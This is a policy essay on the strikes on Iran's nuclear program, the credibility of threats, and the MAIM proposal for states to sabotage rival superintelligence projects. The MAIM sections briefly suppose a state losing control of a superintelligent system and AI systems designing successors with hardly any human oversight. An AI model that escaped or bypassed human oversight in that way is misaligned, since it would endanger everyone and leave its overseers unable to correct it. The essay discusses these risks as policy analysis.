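The bombing delayed Iran's nuclear program. Ben-Yishai, citing anonymous intelligence, military and nuclear experts, reports a setback of three to five years. Trump said in June 2025 that American strikes had "obliterated" the program, but Swan observes that he has not explained why he needed another war eight months later. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a more restrained American foreign policy, concludes that the second war failed to end the program.

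A delay of several years is a real achievement for a government that vowed to prevent a bomb, and Israel's threats had not stopped Iran from building these plants. But destroying centrifuges and laboratories does not undo the enrichment Iran has already done. Since June 2025, the IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kg of 60 percent uranium, although its guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. Levaton, in *Eisenkot sees no immediate threat from Iran requiring military action*, quotes Eisenkot as calling this uranium, which nobody has destroyed or removed, "the gravest threat from Iran". With this uranium, Iran could need less time to build a bomb than an estimate based on damaged buildings suggests, particularly if it has a small undiscovered enrichment plant.

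Iran may have an enrichment plant that the IAEA has not inspected. It declared the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day, when Israel attacked. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. But the agency said in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The only site its inspectors have visited in Iran since the first war is the Bushehr power reactor, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent.

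Iran says it is keeping inspectors out because of threats of attack. It told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss resuming inspections amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by Trump to attack its nuclear facilities, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on the program, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. The threats may be partly an excuse, because Iran gains bargaining power when nobody knows where its uranium is. But an official who expects another bombing would also have good reason not to confirm the uranium's location.

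In 2012 Netanyahu drew his red line at enrichment because other countries could see enrichment happening. Later attacks destroyed or damaged most of the plants inspectors used to visit, and the IAEA lost track of the uranium as a result. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) quotes Grossi's proposal for "gradual, technical steps" to bring inspectors back. Until they return, Israel and the United States must rely much more on spies to tell whether Iran has crossed any new line they draw.

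### Iran's debate over a bomb

The wars made it easier for Iranians to argue for a bomb in public. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei, said on Iranian television that he would support building one if he could go back to the 1990s, when he was defense minister. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons* opens with his remark. The choice he regretted long predates Netanyahu's red line, which suggests that Iran had its own reasons for going without a bomb. His regret also suggests that some senior officials blamed that restraint for leaving Iran open to attack.

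A year later, influential officials were openly calling for a bomb. Sharifi writes in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* that Khamenei's death may not have invalidated his fatwa against nuclear weapons but has weakened the political taboo around it. His son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, has stayed out of public view and has not overturned the ruling. By killing Khamenei, Israel and the United States may have weakened a restraint that had kept Iran from building a bomb.

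In an interview published on 21 November 2026, Araghchi said that "up to this point, our doctrine has not changed", and acknowledged that a change had both supporters and opponents. He added that Russia and China were against it, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* (2026). Iran would say much the same about its doctrine if it were secretly building a bomb, and even if it were not, it might let the debate continue in order to frighten its enemies. His remark about Russia and China is more informative, because their opposition gives Iran a reason for restraint unrelated to Israeli bombs.

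Iran has not softened on enrichment either. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) found in July that Tehran still refused to give up enrichment on its own soil and had added control of the Strait of Hormuz to its red lines. Freilich expected that if the war ended as just another round of fighting, Iran would have "a far greater incentive to race to a bomb". No public evidence shows that such a race has begun. Iran's restraint since June 2025 could come from fear, the fatwa, its allies' advice or the damage to its laboratories. Without inspections, outsiders are even less able to tell these causes apart than they were before the wars.

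### How Iran could believe the threats and still refuse

The analysis in Egypt Independent argued that Iran refused to yield in 2026 because it no longer believed the threats. Reader Supported News' *For Iran, Trump's Threats Are Credible, His Promises Are Not* instead draws on Schelling's argument that compelling an opponent to yield requires a credible assurance as well as a credible threat. On this view, Iran's leaders believed that Trump would attack if they refused but did not believe he would leave them alone if they agreed.

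A simple example with assumed numbers shows why the promise matters as much as the threat. Suppose Iran would lose 100 points from an attack and 40 from giving up enrichment. Suppose also that its leaders see a 90 percent chance of attack if they refuse and a 10 percent chance if they comply. They would then lose 90 points on average by refusing and 50 by complying (10 from the remaining risk of attack and 40 from the concession), so they should comply.

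Now suppose the threat becomes more credible, so that the leaders see a 95 percent chance of attack if they refuse, but they also see a 70 percent chance if they comply. The expected loss is 95 from refusing and 110 from complying, so they should refuse, even though they believe the threat more than before. Complying makes sense only if it lowers the risk of attack enough to offset the loss from the concession. In this example that requires a reduction of at least 40 percentage points, and complying now lowers the risk by only 25. A country that gives up its means of defense might also suffer more in a later attack, which would make complying still less attractive.

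This is the assurance dilemma that Pauly describes. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book, he writes that an effective threat must not leave the target "damned if they do and damned if they don't". *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that promises to spare a target that complies depend on the threatening state's power and its reputation for restraint. The fleet Trump sent in January 2026 made his threat to attack more believable, but it did not show that he would hold back if Iran signed a deal.

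Iran's leaders had several reasons to doubt that he would. Trump had left the 2015 agreement while Iran was keeping to it, the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026 each came two days before scheduled talks, and Witkoff's message that the American raid of 2025 was a one-off had proved false. Some Israelis also say that no agreement would be enough. RMF24 reports that in November 2026 David Barnea, a former head of the Mossad, called for another war as soon as conditions allowed. He said that a deal with Iran's rulers would never work and that the aim should be to topple them. An Iranian leader who thinks Barnea's view reflects Israeli policy has little reason to give up enrichment.

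The American and Israeli governments can fairly reply that Iran never carried out the concessions they demanded in 2025 and 2026, so nobody knows whether complying would have spared it. Iran also attacked ships after signing the June memorandum, under which it had received sanctions relief, and a promise that depends on good behavior doesn't protect a country that breaks the terms. But that relief was for reopening the strait, so it gave Iran little evidence about whether it would be safe after giving up its uranium.

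Iran's preparations can help show which explanation is right, because a government that dismisses a threat has no reason to prepare for it. In January 2026 Khamenei reportedly took shelter in a bunker in Tehran. Between 15 and 20 February Iran exported oil at three times the normal rate and ran down its storage, which suggests it may have expected to lose its ports. The digging at Natanz and Isfahan is also consistent with preparing for another attack. Iran's leaders apparently believed the threat in February but still refused at least part of what Trump demanded, which supports the view that his promises were weaker than his threats.

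Disbelief better explains the months after April. By then Trump had repeatedly threatened to destroy Iran and then extended a ceasefire, the war was unpopular in the United States, and Iran had found that it could disrupt the world's oil supply. Its leaders could reasonably have doubted that he would return to full-scale war. Complying may also have meant giving up too much, whatever they believed about an attack. *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* argues that the United States moved from deterrence to compellence without matching its aims to its means. In the arithmetic above, if Iran loses 90 points instead of 40 by giving up enrichment, it refuses even in the first case, where the promise is quite believable.

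Inspections can show that a country is complying, which gives the other side less reason to attack. But to prove that it is not building a bomb, Iran would now have to show inspectors where the 440 kg of uranium is, and if that information leaked, Israel and the United States would know where to strike. Iran could accept that risk only if it trusted them not to attack once they knew.

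## What proposals to threaten rival AI projects take from Iran

In March 2025, three months before Israel attacked Iran, *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by three Americans, proposed that states hold a similar threat over one another's most advanced AI projects. The three were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that bid for AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

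### How the threat would work

*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that one state alone might acquire superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. That state might then invent weapons nobody else could match, and perhaps find a way to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes the paper's comparison of this advantage to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. The state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong.

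*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed by the same authors, applies this to particular governments. If China were about to develop superintelligence first, Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. Xi Jinping might do the same to the United States, as might Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of winning the race himself.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defines as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from research that people do with AI's help. For example, thousands of AI systems might design their own successors with hardly any human oversight. The United States and China may be only months apart in AI, but if one of them automated its research, it might pull so far ahead in those months that the other could never catch up.

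Under the proposal, a worried state would escalate its sabotage in steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to stop. Governments would also discuss their red lines with rivals, accept inspections, and put data centers in remote places without heavily fortifying them.

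MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after being hit first. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, while under MAIM the sabotage comes before the feared weapon exists. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, though the original paper's phrase, "preventive sabotage", is more accurate. MAIM's aims are also more modest. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will delay a destabilizing project for some years, until states can reach a verifiable agreement.

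### What its defenders take from Iran

In September 2025, three months after American bombers hit Fordow, Hendrycks and Khoja mentioned Iran in a single clause of their argument, writing that MAIM is "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They were explaining how MAIM differs from nuclear retaliation, and the comparison is apt for that purpose. They did not mention Israel or its years of warnings, or argue that those warnings had changed what Iran did.

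Israel's record matters more to the same essay's argument about red lines. Critics had complained that MAIM lacks clear ones. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated AI research is a usable line, and that precise lines announced in advance are "not necessarily essential". American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Laws also work with loose terms such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which has no agreed test, is too vague to be a useful threshold. They expect governments to clarify their lines through continuing talks or, failing that, through small early attacks that show a line has been crossed.

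The power grid is weak evidence, since a rival could have other reasons for not attacking it. Iran is a harder test of the same claim because Israel made a vague threat and enforced it late. The case should encourage MAIM's supporters only if Israel meant its threats all along and they made Iran more cautious in the years before the attack. Israel's vow to prevent an Iranian bomb fits these conditions best, though Iran may have held back for other reasons, and the red line on enrichment did not stop Iran.

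The other two readings of the record support MAIM less. If Israel simply attacked when attacking became less risky, its red lines had little effect on Iran's conduct. If Israel was mainly trying to alarm Washington, it succeeded on sanctions because it had a much stronger ally that could impose them. Neither the United States nor China has an ally like that against the other.

The bombing probably set Iran's program back by a few years, and a supporter could make the more modest argument that this is about what MAIM is supposed to achieve. But Israel and the United States gained those years by attacking, so the delay supports sabotage rather than deterrence.

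Delay in carrying out a threat is a bigger problem with AI than it was with Iran. Israel waited more than two years after Iran crossed the 2012 line. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have an intelligence recursion producing superintelligence in months to years, so a government as slow as Israel's could easily find that its rival had already built it. Self-improving AI systems would also keep improving during the delay, whereas Iran's uranium sat in storage.

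### Lines that outsiders can't monitor

David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction. He agrees that states will act against a rival that is building it. But in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that deterrence needs a line that the threatening side can monitor and the other side can't get around, and that automated AI research meets neither condition.

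Part of his reasoning is that there may be no moment when the line is crossed. AI takes over research gradually, and a rival can keep each step too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. In April 2025 this was a forecast. By October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) said that the early stages had arguably begun, given how much AI engineering coding agents were doing. Abilities also tend to arrive together, so a company that trains a better programming model will probably get a better AI researcher too, even if it wasn't trying to. Developers can then improve the model considerably after training, in ways they can't fully foresee.

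Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, so it needs inspections before it can make the threat meant to secure them. The Iranian case partly supports him. Iran admitted inspectors under agreements it had accepted, and kept them away from its enrichment sites after it was bombed.

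Abecassis proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centers. Netanyahu gave much the same reason for drawing his line at enrichment. The drawback is that a state can cross either line while plausibly denying that it is building anything dangerous, because enriched uranium also fuels power stations and data centers also run ordinary online services. Abecassis accepts that his line would delay some of AI's benefits.

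Jason Ross Arnold doubts that even chips and data centers are a reliable guide to a rival's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American counterparts. Better algorithms, which satellites can't photograph, accounted for part of the difference. Spies would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories, plus others in Europe and China, and the side being watched might suspect them of stealing the research rather than monitoring it.

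Arnold describes two ways American analysts could misjudge China. They might see it stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, or they might miss a real breakthrough. Missing a breakthrough could be fatal, so each side would lean toward acting on thin evidence. A state that expected its rival to reason this way would be tempted to strike first.

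Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that talks and inspections would reduce it. Rivals would indeed misjudge each other anyway, but a wrong estimate is more likely to end in an attack if governments have already promised sabotage at some threshold. Even with inspectors and Israeli agents in the country, the American and Israeli governments publicly disagreed about how close Iran was to a bomb. AI research has no measurable equivalent of uranium and no inspection agency like the IAEA.

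Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think mutual threats of sabotage can stay stable only while rivals can see into each other's projects and disrupt them. This creates a further difficulty, because laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but not secure enough to keep out a hostile government.

### Whether a state would dare to carry it out

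*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence in April 2025. It lists seven things that make nuclear retaliation dependable. They say MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an unmistakable line, a visible attack, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful, including whether the response would work. Companies can rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere.

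Hendrycks and Khoja object that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, and that an AI company that fears sabotage has a reason to hold back even if nobody could prove who did it. That is a good answer on attribution, but it is less convincing against Wildeford and Delaney's other objection, that the victim might hit back. The Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear review that the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. So China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than a nuclear war.

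The comparison with Iran is weakest on retaliation. Israel held off attacking Iran while Hezbollah could retaliate, and struck after Hezbollah had been defeated. Unlike Iran, China and the United States have nuclear weapons, and neither can remove the danger of nuclear retaliation by first defeating the other's allies. A closer precedent may be the American decision in the 1960s not to bomb China's nuclear program.

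Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, an American research institute, wrote in early 2026 that the threat "just isn't credible". He says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Israel's target list for Iran was about that long, but Iran was a much weaker opponent. Hendrycks and Khoja think disruption would be far easier than this implies. They say leading projects need enormous data centers that give off too much heat to be easily built underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The disagreement is partly about the aim. Crippling a country's whole AI industry might take hundreds of strikes, but stopping one project might take only a few, or none if a cyberattack worked.

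Delaney later estimated the odds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three hold. The inputs are one researcher's judgments, but they show how three steps can each be fairly likely while the combined outcome is unlikely. The 25 percent also includes cases where China carries out the sabotage, so the chance that a threat alone would be enough must be lower.

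He points out that American officials might take China's next "final warning" for a bluff, because many earlier ones came to little. Israel's missed dates raised a similar problem. But he thinks a state could show that it was serious by starting with minor sabotage, and that a vague red line can still deter. For example, no NATO country has said exactly what would make it shoot down a Russian jet, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would.

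### Why a credible threat might still fail

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had raised a different objection in 2025. A state that fully believes its rival will sabotage its AI program can avoid the sabotage by stopping the program, but then it loses the program anyway. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, stopping "would entail essentially the same costs" as suffering the attack.

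Suppose the program is worth 100 points to the state, and the sabotage has an 80 percent chance of destroying it. The state loses 100 points for certain if it stops and 80 on average if it carries on, so it should carry on. The threat works only if the attack would also do more than 25 points of other damage, because 80 percent of 125 is 100. MIRI likewise concludes that if sabotage only delays a program, the threatening state will have to add punishment outside AI, which makes a wider war more likely.

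Abecassis gives reasons to expect that sabotage would only delay a rival's AI project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, but it probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects slowed down but neither stopped. He admits that the sample is small.

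Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state that insists on racing would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and its refusal of all talks would reveal its intentions. They also propose attaching the worst threats to the riskiest methods, which is their best reply to the RAND objection. If a state had to give up only fully automated research, it might lose 30 points instead of 100. It would still lose 80 on average by refusing, so it should comply if it expects its rival to keep a promise to leave the rest of the program alone, but Iran's leaders had good reason to doubt such promises.

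In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are more sympathetic to deterrence than the RAND researchers are. They expect deterrence to slow AI rather than stop it, since algorithms and chips would keep improving, but they think slowing is worthwhile because both sides would slow down together. They worry that if laboratories become very hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left, and a state might have to risk nuclear war to keep that threat believable.

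Mazarr adds that a state might try to reach superintelligence before its rival could strike, then use it to block the attack. Quoting the earlier RAND essay, he says each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Hendrycks and Khoja think states would feel that pressure even without MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation would make it easier to manage.

### Data centers in the 2026 war

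Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that people saw missile attacks on data centers as "beyond the pale". That changed within a year. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iranian drones or missiles struck three Amazon data centers in the first days of March 2026, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and knocked out banking and payment services. Egypt Independent later counted at least five data centers that Iran or the United States had attacked, one of them Iranian.

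Iran also made an explicit threat on 3 April, when Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Revolutionary Guards promised the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate, a campus that OpenAI is developing in Abu Dhabi (The Next Web, *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Iran would attack if the United States carried out its own threats against Iranian power plants. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) took the threat seriously because the Guards had already struck other data centers.

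This threat had a trigger, a target and a named attacker, so it was clearer than anything Netanyahu said about enrichment in 2012. But Iran was trying to protect its power plants, not to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, likewise interprets the data center strikes as an attempt to restore deterrence by harming America and its Gulf partners.

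Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, sees a motive closer to MAIM's. He argues that Iran wanted to make the Emirates hesitate over their AI plans, and that it failed. If he is right, a government kept building after real attacks, as the RAND critics would predict. But a few drone strikes on commercial cloud services are a mild version of the attacks MAIM describes, and the Emirates were not close to superintelligence.

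Kutuzov, a writer for the investor news site Oninvest, observed that the MAIM paper had described the bombing of data centers as unlikely, and that it happened almost exactly a year after the paper appeared. The strikes show that governments at war will bomb data centers. They provide much less evidence about whether China or the United States would do so on the other's soil in peacetime to stop a research project.

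Researchers working on preventive attacks against AI have made little use of Iran. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think it could happen if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and cite the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that experts differ enormously on how likely such a war is, with those who proposed MAIM at the high end. It proposes that the United States give other countries reason to believe it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Mazarr wants Washington and Beijing to promise not to attack each other's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry able to withstand an attack.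 Two of the three RAND critics have moved on to alternatives that don't rely on threatening a rival's research.

No government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage a rival's AI program to stop its progress, so MAIM remains a proposal. Abecassis asked in 2025 why nobody was already making such threats, and Mazarr wrote the next year that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking this way. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) does call for an American deterrence strategy for AI, with secret detailed plans and a deliberately less specific public warning. But that strategy would protect American AI systems from theft and sabotage, mainly through sanctions and diplomatic penalties.

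## Which lesson a state threatened over its AI program would draw

The debate over MAIM has mostly been about whether such a threat would work. A threatened government would ask how to avoid an attack, and Iran is the obvious case to study. Chinese officials already have some reason to study it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. According to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the report suggested military strikes on Chinese data centers, and many people criticized the idea as reckless. A threatened government would plan for such strikes even though the suggestion came from a think tank and not from the US government.

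A government threatened over its AI program might conclude from the strikes that a red line can still be enforced years after it was drawn, and stay well away from it. It might instead conclude that red lines matter less than the consequences of an attack for the attacker, or that a state is in the most danger when it is just short of its goal.

### Keeping clear of old lines

A government worried about a rival's old red lines would treat them all as still in force, even if the rival had gone years without enforcing them. If the rival had drawn the line at fully automated AI research, the government would keep people in charge of designing each new model.

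Iran's experience partly supports this caution. Israel bombed the enrichment plants 28 months after Iran was clearly past the line Israel drew in 2012. While Iran stayed below that line, Israel did not openly attack the program. But Hezbollah was intact throughout those years, which gave Israel another reason to hold back.

Israel's targets in June 2025 suggest that Iran would not have avoided attack just by keeping its uranium below the line. Israel bombed missile factories and killed generals, and Netanyahu named missile production as a reason for the war. Staying below the line would have removed only one of Israel's motives.

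RAND researchers name four variables that affect whether a state launches a preventive attack over AI: the shift in power its leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether the leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Clark (2025) quotes their paper in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The researchers do not treat stated lines as a main cause, but a crossed line could still matter indirectly by convincing leaders that the shift in power is about to happen.

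The threatened government would also have to decide how far to stay from its rival's red line. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that an explicit red line lets an opponent safely come right up to it, while a less precise threat might have kept the opponent further away. A government facing a vague line therefore needs a wide margin, and in AI it may not know how much of that margin it has used. Iran could weigh its uranium, but an AI developer can't be nearly as sure what its next model will be able to do. CNAS also warns that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable", so even a careful government could cross a rival's line without knowing it.

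### Keeping the attacker's costs high

A government that focused on how difficult and damaging an attack would be for its rival would pay less attention to the rival's speeches. It would support its allies, spread out and harden its facilities, and build forces that could retaliate.

The timing of Israel's decisions is better evidence for keeping the means to retaliate than for staying clear of red lines. Israel left Iran's enrichment plants alone while Hezbollah could still hit Israel hard, and bombed them six months after Assad fell. The 2026 war adds some evidence for the same lesson. Iran couldn't prevent the first wave of bombing, but it made the war expensive for the United States by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which probably helped keep Trump from returning to full-scale war after April.

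But Iran had left much of its retaliation to allies, and Israel defeated them one at a time. A threatened government that relies on its allies' rockets can lose that protection within months, even if its own weapons program has not changed.

Building up defenses can also bring an attack forward. Israeli officials set June 2025 as the latest date for a strike because they expected Iran to rebuild its air defenses in the second half of the year. Iran's growing missile force, which was supposed to deter Israel, became one of Israel's reasons to strike. A government is safer once its defenses are strong, but it may be in the most danger just before then, because its rival expects to lose the chance to attack.

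Burying the plants only partly protected them. Fordow was too deep for Israel's bombs but not for the American bunker-buster. Iran's 60 percent uranium, which is far easier to move and store than a hall of centrifuges, is still unaccounted for. An AI developer has a similar asset in its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which it can copy to many places, but it can't copy the data center it needs to train the next model.

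Mueller sees several drawbacks to defending an AI industry. The government pays in advance, and tight security and duplicated facilities slow the work they protect. A rival can target whatever remains undefended, so protecting most of the industry may achieve little. In the United States, private companies own most of the infrastructure and may refuse to sacrifice efficiency to guard against a danger they don't believe in. The RAND paper that Clark quotes nevertheless recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that no small group of sites is essential. Frelinger and Mueller would add new capabilities to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival develops.

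Hardening conflicts with MAIM's advice to leave data centers open to sabotage. Mueller accepts that vulnerability can reassure a rival, but a government can't maximize both its protection and its vulnerability. After watching Iran lose Hezbollah and then its enrichment plants, few governments would choose vulnerability unless they got something dependable in return.

### Finishing quickly or not starting

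A third government might conclude, roughly as Brewer did, that Iran was most exposed because it stopped partway. It would then either try to finish its own program quickly and in secret or decide never to begin one.

North Korea is the usual example of the advantage of completing a nuclear weapon. In the same RAND volume, the political scientist James Fearon writes that even an amazing defense industry would not give a country much ability to coerce a state like North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Some Iranian officials now openly call for a bomb, so they evidently envy North Korea's position.

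Iran could not keep even theoretical weapons research secret. Israel used that research to justify the attack, and an actual attempt to build a bomb would have given it a much stronger justification. Being close to a bomb became far more dangerous when attacking became less risky. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent for four years before it was attacked, and it had earlier used its partial program to obtain sanctions relief in the 2015 agreement.

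The strikes also give some support to never starting a program. If Iran had not built enrichment plants, Israel would have had little to bomb at Natanz and Fordow. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor before it was switched on, so a state that has only just started a program is less safe than one that never starts.

It is also hard to say what it would mean to finish an AI program. A country that tests a nuclear weapon shows everyone that it has one. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and that this could sometimes be unworkable. Mueller assumes that spreading AGI through a major economy and military would take more than a few years. During that time, the country would frighten its rivals but would not yet be safe from them.

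Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three ways such fears might lead to war. They think war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a country is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If they are right, hurrying is most dangerous for the country in second place. For example, a Chinese program would be more likely to be attacked while trying to catch up with an existing American AGI than while trying to build AGI first.

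China may have a third option, which Mueller calls a "fast follower" strategy. China would let American companies take the lead, steal what it could of their research, and count on being better at using AGI. It would then have little reason to attack those companies. CNAS recommends a similar course for Washington if China gets AGI first, which is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal it. Iran had no comparable way to benefit from another country's nuclear weapons.

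A secret American effort would probably not stay secret. Delaney expects China to follow American AI development closely, because the companies' security is unlikely to keep Chinese spies out. A Chinese program under tighter central control might be harder to watch.

Governments may hurry anyway. In RAND's model of the race, incentives favor speed until states can coordinate around a shared understanding of the risks. In the RAND volume, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that companies and countries that hurry cut corners on safety and security. The political scientist Sarah Kreps replies, in effect, that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous because rivals will misjudge each other. But she wants the race to be more open as well as faster, so her argument does not support rushing in secret.

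### Nuclear retaliation, uncertain measurements and sabotage

The conclusion about costs fits Iran's experience best of the three. It also changes most when the rivals are the United States and China, because either could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Fearon doubts that AGI would change this. A country planning to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once could not test the plan in advance, and the rival could respond by using decoys, moving its launchers at random and cutting its control systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it in or releasing it from an undersea drone near a port. If he is right, a government that waits for the risk of openly attacking its rival's AI program to fall, as the risk of attacking Iran fell for Israel in 2024, may wait indefinitely.

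Leaders might not believe him, though. Mueller thinks stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. A government convinced that its rival's AI would soon make its own missiles useless might attack while they still worked. That would reverse the order of events in Iran, where Israel attacked after Iran's ability to retaliate had shrunk.

A smaller country with large data centers but no nuclear weapons would be closer to Iran's position, and might have to rely on a powerful ally that is itself an attractive target.

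Rivals would find it harder to agree on how close an AI program was to its goal. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that the tests used to judge AI systems are imprecise and often off target. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that nuclear technology needs visible facilities that serve a narrow range of purposes, while military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspecting either would expose a country's military and commercial secrets. Because AI is hard to measure, a state could hide a program more easily but would find it harder to prove that it had stopped one. Inspectors could certify that Iran was keeping to the 2015 limits, but a government accused of automating its AI research would have no equally simple way to clear itself.

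Covert sabotage is less risky than bombing because it puts no pilots in danger and an attacker who stays hidden may escape retaliation. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's program during years when neither was willing to bomb it, so an AI power should expect sabotage well before any open attack, whether or not it has crossed a red line. Mueller thinks that nuclear arsenals do much to discourage large strikes on American or Chinese infrastructure, but that some smaller attacks would carry little risk of a nuclear response.

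Defenses that usually work may not deter sabotage. A rival with almost nothing to lose by trying may keep trying even if its chances are tiny. Threatening to sabotage the rival's AI in return may not deter it either. Mueller compares a state that is losing the AI race to a chess player happy to give up a rook for the opponent's queen. To deter such a state, the leading state would have to threaten something its rival values more than its AI program.

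Sabotage small enough to hide or deny may do less damage, as Mueller observes, and it did not end Iran's program. A threatened government would therefore get more from good cybersecurity, spare capacity and the ability to trace attacks than from burying its computers in a mountain.

### What the Gulf strikes showed about data centers

Iran's attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centers in March 2026 are the best evidence so far of how exposed such buildings are. A drone damaged the Bahrain site merely by landing nearby (Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

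The strikes knocked out two of the three "availability zones" in Amazon's Emirati region. A cloud company separates its data centers into such zones so that customers can switch to another if one fails. This helps in a fire or a power cut, but an enemy can hit several zones on the same day, so spreading data centers across one small country protects them less than it appears to.

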